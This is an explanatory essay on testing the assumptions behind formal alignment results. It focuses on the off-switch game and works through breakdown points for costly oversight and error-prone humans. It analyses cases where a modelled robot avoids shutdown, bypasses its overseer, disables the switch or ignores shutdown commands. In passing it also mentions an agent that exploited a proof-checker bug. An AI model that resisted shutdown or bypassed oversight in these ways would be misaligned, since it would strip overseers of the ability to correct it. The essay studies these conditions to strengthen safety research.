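# Reporting assumption sensitivity in theoretical alignment papers

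## What a formal alignment result assumes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. Much of the work is experimental, but some is mathematical, and the mathematical papers tend to follow the same plan. The authors set up an idealized model, which is a simplified mathematical description of an AI system and the people who oversee it. The authors know this model is false in some respects. They prove a theorem about it, then draw a lesson for real systems.

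The value of a theorem's lesson depends on what happens to the theorem when its model changes. Assumption sensitivity is the degree to which a result changes when someone weakens or replaces one of the model's assumptions. A paper's robustness section reports which of these changes the result survives and which it does not. Alignment theorists seldom write such sections, although empirical economists routinely do.

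*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes a world with a finite number N of possible states. Humans give each state a value between 0 and 1. An AI agent has its own values on the same scale, and its training guarantees only that it disagrees with the humans on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent then optimizes the world for its own values, with ever greater power. Suppose the humans do not value all states equally and rate no state a perfect 1. Then training can let through an agent that drives human value to its minimum if and only if β ≥ 1/N. One wrong state is enough because an agent that gives the worst state a 1 and values every other state correctly will steer toward the worst state. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure and not rely on training alone. They suggest quantilizers,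 which pick an action from some top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best one.

The assumption that the humans "rate no state a perfect 1" affects how much error training can tolerate. In a second theorem, Cross and colleagues let the humans rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic agent must then undervalue all of those states as well as overvalue a bad one, so training can tolerate more error. Their example is a railway junction with four settings, one of which crashes two trains. If the humans rate the best setting 0.9, an error rate of one in four can allow the crash. If they rate it 1.0, the threshold doubles to two in four.

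### A true theorem and a doubtful lesson

A theorem is a conditional statement: if its assumptions hold, its conclusion follows. Real training comes with no guarantee about every state of the world, but this does not refute Cross and colleagues' theorem. When an assumption fails for real systems, however, the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion about them. The conclusion might still hold for some other reason, or because a weaker assumption would have been enough, but someone has to check whether it does.

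Solow (1956) wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." For him, good theorizing meant simplifying in such a way that the results are not very sensitive to the simplifications. He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and held that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic.

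Solow was criticizing the Harrod–Domar model of growth, which predicts growing unemployment or prolonged inflation unless the savings rate, the capital needed per unit of output and the growth of the labour force happen to match. He dropped the assumption that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, and kept the model's other assumptions. Once firms could substitute labour for capital, this chance match was no longer always necessary, and with the standard Cobb–Douglas production function it was never necessary. The original derivation was valid, but its warning about real economies depended on the dubious assumption of fixed proportions.

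In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) uses the term "chameleon" for a model that escapes this kind of scrutiny, one whose conclusions people apply to the world even though its assumptions have dubious connections to it. Pfleiderer's list of excuses for such assumptions includes mathematical elegance, tractability, and standard use in the literature. Alignment researchers have made similar complaints about their own field. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, says it is "not an argument, just a wish" to assume a limit on an AI system's capabilities merely because the limit makes a proof work.

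*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of mathematical work on how AI systems infer goals from human data, argues for quantitative safety guarantees because their assumptions can be made explicit and audited. It also acknowledges that any method for learning human goals will rest on assumptions about ethics and psychology that nobody should expect to get exactly right. It therefore calls a method's sensitivity to small and moderate errors in those assumptions a crucial question.

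### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a good detailed example because its main result takes two lines to prove and later authors have challenged its assumptions in several ways. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) address the familiar worry that a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is turned off. They propose making the robot unsure what the human wants, so that a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

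The game has one robot, one human and one decision. The robot has a possible action whose value to the human is u. It wants whatever is good for her, but it does not know u and has only a probability distribution over it. The human does know u. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which gives her u.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
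- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a value of u, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

Choosing to wait is called deference. A rational human who knows u lets the robot proceed when u is at least zero and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth max(u, 0). The rest is short:

$$\max(u,0)\ge u \quad\text{and}\quad \max(u,0)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } u,$$

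$$\text{so}\quad E[\max(u,0)]\ge E[u] \quad\text{and}\quad E[\max(u,0)]\ge 0.$$

E[·] is the expected value under the robot's beliefs. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative.

Suppose the action is worth +3 to the human with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. If it waits, the human blocks the action exactly when it would hurt her, so the expected value is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

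| The robot's choice | What the human gets | Expected value | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | u | E[u] | 1.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | max(u, 0) | E[max(u, 0)] | 2.4 |

Waiting beats acting by 1.0, which is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents (0.2 × 5). In general, when the robot leans towards acting, the advantage of waiting equals the expected harm that the veto would prevent, so it shrinks as the robot grows more confident that acting is good. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with a robot assistant that may book a hotel for its owner. If the robot thinks the booking's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright yields 10 and asking first yields 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking yields 40 and asking yields 40.5, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

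The inequality in the proof is simple arithmetic, but the step before it, which values waiting at max(u, 0), is open to dispute because it assumes that the human knows u and acts on it. The robot defers because the human's choice carries information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how much depends on this by replacing the human with a chance event that lets the robot proceed with a fixed probability p, whatever u is. Waiting is then worth only p × E[u], which can never exceed the better of acting and switching off. In the numerical case, a coin flip would make waiting worth 0.7, half of what acting yields.

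The theorem's only explicit condition is that the human follows a rational policy. Neth points out that it also assumes the robot maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and has perfect access to what the human prefers.

### What happens when an assumption changes

Another easily missed assumption in the payoffs is that waiting does not reduce them. Real oversight takes someone's time, and some actions lose their value if they come late. If waiting reduces the payoff by c and everything else stays the same, then in the numerical case waiting yields 2.4 − c and acting still yields 1.4, so the robot strictly prefers to wait as long as c is below 1. This is a small example of a relaxation experiment, which means deriving or computing a result again after weakening one or more assumptions and holding the rest fixed.

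The value c = 1 is the breakdown point, the smallest departure from an assumption at which the conclusion stops holding. A counterexample is a specific case that meets the weakened assumptions but violates the conclusion. For instance, c = 1.5 is a counterexample because waiting then yields 0.9 and the robot acts without asking. This shows that deference is not guaranteed once waiting reduces the payoff. It doesn't show whether deference first fails at c = 1.4 or at c = 0.001, which readers need to know to apply the result.

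The answer also depends on the robot's beliefs. The breakdown point equals the advantage of waiting, so it is 1 in the numerical case but only 0.5 for the confident hotel-booking robot, on a booking with an expected value of 40. A more confident robot would have a breakdown point closer to zero, and for any cost above zero, some belief would make the robot skip the question. It would therefore be accurate to report that deference survives moderate costs in the numerical case, but not that it survives small costs in general.

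In a fragility statement, an author names the change in assumptions that would make a result fail, or says that this is unknown. For the example above, the author might write, "A robot that expects its action to help stops deferring once the loss from waiting exceeds the expected harm that the human's veto would prevent." An author who had not done the calculation could still write, "We do not know whether the result holds when waiting causes a loss." The second statement is less useful than the first, but much better than saying nothing.

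Changes to a model vary in size, and it matters which kind an author has tried. The smallest is a change to a parameter. If the probability of a good outcome rises from 0.8 to 0.9, acting yields 2.2 and waiting yields 2.7. If the probability stays at 0.8 but the bad outcome is −50, acting becomes far worse, while waiting still yields 2.4. The theorem already covers every such case, so an author who ran a thousand of them and reported that the robot always deferred would have added nothing to the two-line proof.

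An author can make a deeper change by altering the shape of a function. In the game, the human's behaviour is a function of u, and she lets the robot proceed with probability 0 when u is negative and probability 1 otherwise. A more realistic function would rise smoothly, so that she wavers when little is at stake and is reliable when much is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try one such curve in the second half of their paper, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) returns to the irrational human in a more general version of the game. An author can also drop an assumption altogether. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the human and the robot see the same things, and found that even a robot that assists a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown.

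Philosophers of science use slightly different categories. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008), a study of predator–prey models, distinguishes parameter, structural and representational robustness. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) explains that a structural test may remove, relax, add or replace an assumption. Structural tests therefore cover both a new curve for the human and a human who lacks information. A representational test swaps the whole modelling framework, for instance from equations about animal populations to a simulation of individual animals. Structural sensitivity is a narrower term, meaning that a model's conclusions change when one function is replaced by another of nearly the same shape.

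### The claim that needs support

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game, which has one robot and one switch, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of situations with many humans, many machines, communication, deception and physical coercion. They write that they believe its core insights "generalize beyond this simplification," and they advise designers that a machine will be safer if it is suitably unsure of its own goals. Their evidence consists of the theorem, the extension to a human who makes mistakes, and some calculations of the value lost to the extra uncertainty. They leave a second human, and a human who is unsure what the robot plans, to future work. A robustness section would have to address these cases before the claim about generalizing had much support.

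People also tend to drop a result's qualifications when they repeat it. In the slides for his 2019 talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019), one of the game's original authors, states the theorem as "robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off." On the next line he states a second theorem, that the robot is provably beneficial. Neither line mentions the assumption that the human is rational. Russell may well have given the conditions aloud, but anyone who works from the slide alone sees the conclusion without them.

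Stating a result's assumptions does not settle how strong they should be. Neth describes this choice as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that an AI system is safe. Strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees, but many real systems may not satisfy them. Weak assumptions fit more systems but guarantee much less. For example, once the robot allows for even a small chance that the human's signal misleads it, deference is no longer guaranteed. Neth does not rule out assumptions in between that cover nearly all plausible AI agents and still yield a useful guarantee, but thinks people know too little about what such agents will look like to say whether such assumptions can be found.

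## Listing the assumptions and choosing which to test

A robustness section begins with an assumption list, a table that records each stated or unstated assumption, where the proof uses it, and what is known about what happens when it fails. To build the list, authors can go through the proof line by line and write down what each step needs. They can then go through the definitions, because an assumption built into a definition never appears as a step in the proof.

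The off-switch proof has three steps. The first sets the value of waiting at max(u, 0), which requires a human who knows u and acts on it, a switch that works, and a robot that keeps its promise to hold off. The second takes expected values, which requires the expectations to exist. The third concludes that the robot will wait, which requires a robot that maximizes expected value and counts only what is good for the human.

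Reading this closely also reveals assumptions that the proof does not use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about u matches the true distribution of u. The proof's inequality holds for every u, so it holds under any belief, even a mistaken one. But the lesson drawn from the proof does depend on the assumption, because a robot that is wrongly certain that u is positive sees no difference between waiting and acting, and may go ahead with something the human would have stopped. Such an assumption belongs on the list, with a note that only the lesson depends on it.

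### Assumptions inside the definitions

After defining their version of the game, Garber and colleagues list the definition's assumptions. It attaches no penalty to human feedback, because an approved action has the same payoff as an unapproved one. It also restricts the game to finite sets of states and observations. They add that most of their proofs work for infinite sets too, but that one theorem depends on an earlier result proved only for the finite case, so a reader who doubts the restriction knows which theorem to question.

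Their definition also makes the game common knowledge, meaning that both players know the rules, know that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely. The original proof needs a weaker assumption, that the robot knows how the human will respond. The human moves last and already knows u, so she can choose well without knowing anything about the robot's reasoning.

Papers that generalize a model are another place to look, because whatever a later author had to add was missing before. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information for the robot, costs for asking and overseeing, and repeated rounds. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects a shelf bracket that is about to give way, and the operator on the floor cannot see it. To get back to the original game, one would set the number of rounds to one, the costs to zero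 and the robot's private information to nothing. Each of these settings is an assumption of the original. (Tong's own recipe gives the human only one possible set of preferences, which removes the uncertainty that makes the original robot defer.)

Other authors have changed other parts of the game:

- Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, allows errors in the robot's model of what the human values.
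- Freedman and Gleave, in the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, vary the single round, the rational human and the free feedback, one at a time.
- Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human have several utility functions at once. A single one is the typical assumption in work on shutdown, according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).
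- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes it depend on the state of the world whether the switch works.

Together these give the following list for the theorem about a rational human.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | How it could fail in a real system | Who has varied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human chooses rationally | Valuing waiting at max(u, 0) | A toddler alone in a self-driving car can reach the switch | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*; Benavoli and colleagues; *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* |
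| The human knows u | Valuing waiting at max(u, 0) | The robot has seen damage that she cannot see | Garber and colleagues; Tong |
| She can always compare the action with switching off | Comparing u with 0 | She has several goals and cannot rank the outcomes | Benavoli and colleagues |
| Waiting costs nothing | An approved action pays the same u as an unapproved one | The operator takes ten minutes to answer | *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*; Tong |
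| There is one round | Switching off is worth 0, with no later rounds to lose | The robot expects to be useful tomorrow | *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*; Tong |
| The switch works | Pressing it yields 0 | The command stops only one of several running copies | *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* |
| The robot's payoff is the human's payoff | The robot ranks its options by u | A programming error reverses a sign in its reward | Carey |
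| The robot maximizes expected value | The robot picks the option with the highest expected value | A trained system has habits that fit no utility function | Neth |
| Expected values exist | Averaging over u | Ever rarer and ever larger losses leave u with no finite average | Nobody named here; finite sets guarantee it in Garber and colleagues' version |
| The robot can predict how she will respond | Valuing waiting at max(u, 0) | The operator does not know that silence counts as approval | Nobody named here; Garber and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues assume common knowledge |
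| The robot cannot bypass her, learn u elsewhere and then decide | The robot has only three options | It disables the switch, reads her messages and then decides | Nobody named here; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a limitation |

### Which assumptions to test first

Nobody can test every combination of assumptions. Even if each assumption could only be kept or dropped, eleven of them would give 2,048 versions of the game. It makes sense to rank the assumptions by how doubtful each one is and how much of the proof depends on it.

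To judge how much rests on an assumption, strike it out and mark every step that no longer follows. In their theorem about a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief is a normal distribution, because the proof uses the identity

$$E[X f(X)] = E[X]\,E[f(X)] + \sigma^2 E[f'(X)],$$

which holds when X is normal with variance σ² (f′ is the slope of f). Without normality their formula for the robot's incentive has no proof, while the theorem about a rational human is untouched. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* describes normal beliefs as often unnatural. The assumption is therefore a strong candidate for testing in one theorem and irrelevant to the other.

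How doubtful an assumption is remains a matter of judgement, but authors should at least judge it for the situation in which the result has to work. Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed. Designers may be fairly sure that their robot has the right model of human values, but needing to press the button is evidence that it does not. Because exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, Carey also expects designers to rely on many approximations, any of which could contain a bug. Carey would prefer a shutdown guarantee to depend on one small verified module rather than on the robot's entire set of beliefs.

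By these standards, the assumption that feedback is free belongs near the top of the list, since it is rarely true and the value of waiting depends directly on it. The proof relies just as much on expected values existing, but few people would doubt that for a hotel booking, so one sentence about it is enough. The row about bypassing the human and learning u elsewhere looks neglected. An AI assistant with access to its owner's messages could plausibly do this, and testing that possibility would probably teach readers more than another model of a human who makes mistakes.

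Before seeing any results, authors should fix the range over which they will vary the chosen assumption. In the earlier numerical case, deference failed once waiting cost more than 1. An author who varies the cost from 0 to 0.9 can report that the robot always waits, while one who varies it from 0 to 2 will report failure over half the range. Both reports would be accurate, so the range has to come from outside the model, for instance from data on how long operators take to answer and what the delay costs. Published examples are a poor guide. Carey's robot expects the human to choose at random less than 1% of the time, whereas in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* the human wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time. Both figures are illustrations, and an author could cite whichever one gives the answer they want.

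### Guarantees, impossibility results and examples

The right test also depends on the kind of claim the paper makes. A guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, so one counterexample under weaker assumptions is enough to show that the guarantee doesn't hold under them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a guarantee that a small set of utilities is enough to make an assistant corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. A referee could weaken one condition and look for a game in which the assistant resists. Finding none, even in a thousand games, would not prove that the guarantee still holds.

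Impossibility results need different treatment. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that machine learning cannot produce AI that is both highly capable and perfectly safe, and lists four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to fit any pattern on a large set of inputs.
- "Safe" means safe on every possible input.
- The risk of catastrophe never falls as alignment error rises.
- Society tolerates less error as systems become more capable.

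If the proofs still worked without one of these assumptions, the result would be stronger because it would rule out more. Yao attempts something similar by extending the results from zero error to small errors. The extension isn't automatic, because perfectly safe policies can have zero volume even when nearly safe ones have positive volume, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point but some chance of landing within a centimetre of it. Yao says the extension holds "under general conditions", and those conditions belong on the assumption list.

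An impossibility result is vulnerable to any additional assumption that real systems could satisfy and that would let them escape the result. Yao proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Engineers might still restrict themselves to systems that are easy to verify, and Yao names limiting capability as one way forward. Freedman and Gleave found an escape from a negative result of their own. In their repeated game, the robot had a reason to ignore a shutdown command because it might still have something useful to offer in a later round. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", removed that reason.

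Authors can make a negative result harder to dismiss by granting favourable assumptions at the start. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility …*, a forum post summarizing two papers, reports lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment that apply even in best-case scenarios. To avoid the conclusion, a critic then has to find a realistic assumption even more favourable than those the proof grants.

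A claim that something can happen needs only one example. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that vets code for deleting files but cannot see which version of the operating system the user has. Always asking first yields an average payoff of 1, while running older code without asking and asking only about newer code yields 7/4. Checking the arithmetic is enough to establish that bypassing a rational human can be the best policy.

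Changing the payoffs cannot refute the claim that bypassing is possible, but it does limit what anyone should infer from the example. Running older code on the newer system loses only 1 in the example. If it lost 4, the assistant would do best to switch itself off when it saw older code. A paper therefore needs a robustness check if it claims that bypassing is common, but not if it claims only that bypassing is possible.

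### What a proof checker contributes

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Anyone who formalizes a theorem in Lean has to write down every hypothesis it needs.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents an AI system that helps authors list the assumptions in a whole paper. Its developers tried it on their own paper about treatment effects in extreme events and found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The system also spelled out 94 readings that the text had left implicit. One step in the proof of the main formula relied on treatment being unrelated to the potential outcomes even after fixing the hidden noise, which did not follow from the stated assumptions. In a counterexample that met those assumptions, the formula gave 3/2 when the true effect was 3/4. An AI reviewer found this gap by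 going through the proof step by step, before any translation into Lean. For each formalized theorem, the system then shows every Lean hypothesis beside the assumption it encodes and marks those missing from the paper's text, which gives authors most of an assumption list.

Software can also detect hypotheses that a proof never uses. In *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) describe such a check for Lean's mathematical library, and another that flags one particular hypothesis when a weaker version would do. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes a rule against unused hypotheses in its instructions for AI agents. If the translation into Lean is right, the theorem holds without the unused hypothesis. But an unused hypothesis can also mean that the translation is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes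 an olympiad problem whose Lean version introduces a number n but never uses it.

These checks miss hypotheses that a proof uses but could do without. Suppose someone proved the off-switch theorem for a normal belief and used normality only to show that E[u] exists. The checks would not flag normality, although the proof would work for any belief with a finite average. *Revisiting Parametricity* (2017) describes a stricter test, which is to simplify the proof as far as possible and then look for hypotheses it no longer uses. This test does not find every unnecessary hypothesis either.

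The checks also miss assumptions inside definitions. If the formal game gives the same payoff u when the robot acts alone and when the human approves, the assumption that feedback doesn't reduce the payoff is built into the game and doesn't appear among the hypotheses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes games between programs that can read each other's source code, without project-specific axioms. This rules out unproved claims in the derivation, but readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe real programs.

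Checking a proof gives no evidence that its assumptions are true of the world. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) handles this well. It relies on Lean only for the derivations and states separately what must hold before they apply to a deployed system. Yao reports that a Lean verification of *The Alignment Trap* is in progress, but completing it would not show that society's tolerance for error shrinks, as the paper assumes.

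According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), two recent versions of Lean fixed four soundness bugs, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a contradiction. Such bugs are probably a much smaller worry than a doubtful assumption about human behaviour. In the forum post *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment …*, a proof-assistant specialist similarly warns that the gap between the world and a specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the software.

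In the comments on that post, a reader proposed formalizing the assumptions behind all current alignment proposals. The post's author objected that formal methods "do not second guess assumptions". The reader agreed that this makes formal certificates of real-world alignment largely intractable, but suggested a table with alignment approaches as rows and the assumptions each one needs as columns. Researchers could rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are, and make progress by replacing broad assumptions (for example, that purely self-supervised learning does not produce strategic behaviour) with better-grounded ones. The reader thought the main argument for each approach, in ordinary language, might be enough to start with.

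Counting the assumptions in such a table would be misleading because the total depends on which ones are included. The off-switch theorem has one if only its explicit condition counts, but the list above gives it eleven. The columns could be more useful than the ranking because they show which assumptions many approaches share, and a shared assumption is worth testing once for all of them.

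## Weakening an assumption and measuring where the result stops holding

A proof that needs a perfectly rational human gives no information about one who is nearly rational. A relaxation experiment deals with this by turning the assumption into a number. Suppose the human in the off-switch game presses the wrong button with probability e. The original assumption is the case e = 0, and an author can ask how far e may rise before the robot stops deferring. The procedure has four steps:

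1. Find the first step of the proof that uses the assumption, and rewrite it with the number left free.
2. Derive the conclusion again, keeping every other assumption as it was.
3. Solve for the value at which the conclusion fails, which is the breakdown point.
4. Set the number back to zero and check that the original theorem returns.

The paper should then report the breakdown point instead of calling the result "robust". "Deference is robust to human error" could mean that the robot still defers at error rates up to 30% or only up to 1%, and the off-switch game can produce either figure.

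### A human who presses the wrong button

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result. Let G = E[max(u, 0)] be the expected gain from cases where the action is good, and L = E[max(−u, 0)] the expected loss from cases where it is bad. Acting without asking is worth G − L. In the earlier example (+3 with probability 0.8, −5 with probability 0.2), G is 2.4 and L is 1.

A human who errs with probability e blocks that fraction of the good cases and lets through the same fraction of the bad ones, so waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL. This is at least as much as acting yields when

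$$e \le \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Waiting must also be at least as good as switching off, which requires e ≤ G/(G + L), but this is the easier condition whenever the robot leans towards acting. At e = 0 waiting is worth G, as in the original theorem. The breakdown point depends heavily on what the robot believes:

| The robot's belief about u | G | L | Breakdown point for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 with probability 0.8, −5 otherwise | 2.4 | 1 | 29% |
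| +3 with probability 0.95, −5 otherwise | 2.85 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Hotel booking, anywhere from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel booking, anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

A more confident robot tolerates less error, just as it tolerates a smaller penalty for waiting. The last row reproduces a figure that Neth derived from the robot's beliefs after each answer. In that version of the hotel story, the owner's answer may mislead the robot because the line is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth adds that at any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will book without asking.

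The breakdown point over all possible beliefs is therefore zero, even though each belief that allows for some harm has a positive breakdown point. A paper has to make clear which of the two it is reporting. It can also report an intermediate breakdown point by restricting the set of beliefs. For example, if designers could guarantee that L is at least a tenth of G, the robot would tolerate any error rate up to 1/11, or about 9%.

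The same threshold determines when a robot that is free to ignore a "no" would do so. Ignoring it is better when eG is greater than (1 − e)L, which happens when e is above L/(G + L). So a robot that would rather not ask would also overrule the answer. In Neth's example, where the error rate is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book regardless of what its owner said.

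Nothing so far requires the robot's beliefs to be right. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the action is good with probability 0.8, but the robot puts that probability at 0.95. The robot acts without asking because the human's error rate is above its 8% threshold for deferring. The human gets 1.4 on average, but would have got 2.06 if the robot had waited. Neth uses this point to criticize the game as a safety proposal. The robot's uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but once signals can mislead, they have to get the robot's prior beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

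A reader commenting on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* made the related objection that irrationality is mostly harmless as long as the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational. The arithmetic partly supports this. A robot that thinks the human is perfect will keep deferring to someone who errs 40% of the time, leaving her with a payoff of 1.04 instead of the 1.4 she would have got if the robot had acted. An author who relaxes the assumption that the human is rational should therefore vary both the true error rate and the robot's estimate of it.

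### Relaxing two assumptions together

Now bring back the cost c of asking. Waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL − c, and it is at least as good as acting when

$$c \le L - e(G+L).$$

In the base case the condition is c ≤ 1 − 3.4e. An error rate of 0.2 passes when asking is free, and a cost of 0.6 passes when the human is perfect:

| Error rate e | Cost c | Waiting | Acting | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
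| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | waits |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.72 | 1.4 | waits |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | waits |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.4 | acts |

The combination fails because both relaxations reduce the same margin. With a perfect human and free questions, waiting is ahead by 1. The human's errors reduce that lead by 0.68 and the cost of asking reduces it by 0.6, for a total of 1.28. A paper that tests each relaxation separately compares each one with the full margin, so it could accurately report that the result holds in both tests, even though the robot would not ask when both relaxations apply.

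On a chart of e against c, the pairs of values that pass when each is tested alone fill a rectangle, with e up to 0.29 and c up to 1. The pairs that pass when both are tested together fill only half of that rectangle, the triangle under the line joining the two breakdown points. The separate breakdown points are worth reporting, but a reader who has both problems at once needs the line.

When each relaxation can only make waiting less attractive, an author can test combinations of them with a single check, using the largest error rate and the largest cost that seem realistic. In the base case the robot still waits at e = 0.1 and c = 0.5, so it also waits at every pair of smaller values.

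Relaxing another assumption can restore the result. Suppose the same action will come up twice with the same value, and the robot asks once and follows the answer both times. At e = 0.2 and c = 0.6, asking now yields 2 × 1.72 − 0.6 = 2.84 and acting yields 2.8, so the robot goes back to asking. The single-round model slightly understates the value of deference for a repeated task.

The interaction is starker in Tong's warehouse example, where the operator cannot see the shelf bracket and knows only that it will give way with some probability q. If she understands that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, q does not affect whether it should ask. The robot should ask only if the probability that she would want a hazardous grasp stopped exceeds the cost of asking divided by the harm avoided, which is 100/840, or about 12%.

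But if she treats the question as uninformative, q matters a great deal. At q = 0.30 she expects the grasp to be worth +49 on average, so she would approve it. The robot predicts this and doesn't ask, and a hazardous grasp goes ahead at an expected loss of 840. She would intervene only once q passed about 0.34. Varying q under the first protocol alone would show no sensitivity to it.

### What the published relaxations found

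Most of the published work concerns human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a parameter β for how error-prone their wavering human is. If the robot's normal belief has mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

π(u) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term favors waiting when the robot is unsure and her choices respond to the stakes. The second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. The robot waits as long as the first term is larger. If μ is zero, it waits at every level of β they considered, which fits the simpler formula above, where a robot with G = L tolerates any error rate up to 50%.

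Designers might be able to raise the breakdown point by making the robot less sure of itself, but too much uncertainty makes the game less valuable to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this value is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and that it falls more steeply with extra uncertainty when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* dropped the assumptions of a normal belief and a particular error curve. For any belief and any pattern of errors, the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. The last two numbers distinguish vetoing a good action from approving a bad one, which a single error rate combines. If the human vetoes a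 fraction v of good actions and approves a fraction w of bad ones, waiting is at least as good as acting when vG + wL ≤ L, or 2.4v + w ≤ 1 in the base case.

If her only mistakes are wrong vetoes, the robot stops waiting once she blocks more than 42% of good actions. Wrong approvals alone never give it a reason to stop, because even someone who approves everything leaves it no worse off than if it had acted alone. But if she approves everything, her approval protects nobody, and a paper that reported only whether the robot waits would still count this as a success.

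The theorem printed in that paper contains a slip, which the fourth step of the procedure reveals. The formula for the value of waiting uses the probability that the human judges a bad action correctly, but the last line of the proof uses the probability that she judges it wrongly. If she never errs, the printed version makes waiting worth the same as acting, which contradicts the original result. The corollary that follows is also wrong, because read literally it implies that the robot never prefers to act, however often she errs. The condition in v and w above is based on the last line of the proof.

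Benavoli and colleagues relaxed together the assumptions that the human makes no errors and that communication has no cost. Their human compares the two options with some random noise, and the robot learns her preferences from a set of her past choices. Putting numbers into their formula without the cost shows that a robot whose belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 2 defers until the noise in her comparison reaches a standard deviation of about 3.3. If the belief's standard deviation is 1, the limit falls to about 0.9. When communication has a cost, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even to a perfect human, because it has nothing to learn from her.

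Preferences learned from comparisons have no absolute scale, so a cost of 0.6 can't be interpreted by itself. They therefore measure it against the value of the status quo. In the calculation above, the natural unit is L, and the cost of 0.6 is 60% of the harm that a perfect veto would prevent.

Carey examined what happens when the robot's payoff is not exactly the human's. In the first game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a sign error has turned the penalty into a bonus, so that the robot expects 2 or 54 from the risky action. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she orders. She loses 50 this way in one game out of twenty, and none of her strategies has a positive expected value. The off-switch theorem does not protect her, because this robot is wrongly certain about the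 faulty part.

Carey tested only a 10% probability of a sign error. If that probability is q, the human's best expected payoff in the game is 1.5 − 25.5q, which turns negative at about 5.9%. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because a faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If obedience is hard-coded, a simple strategy gives the human an average payoff of 0.9.

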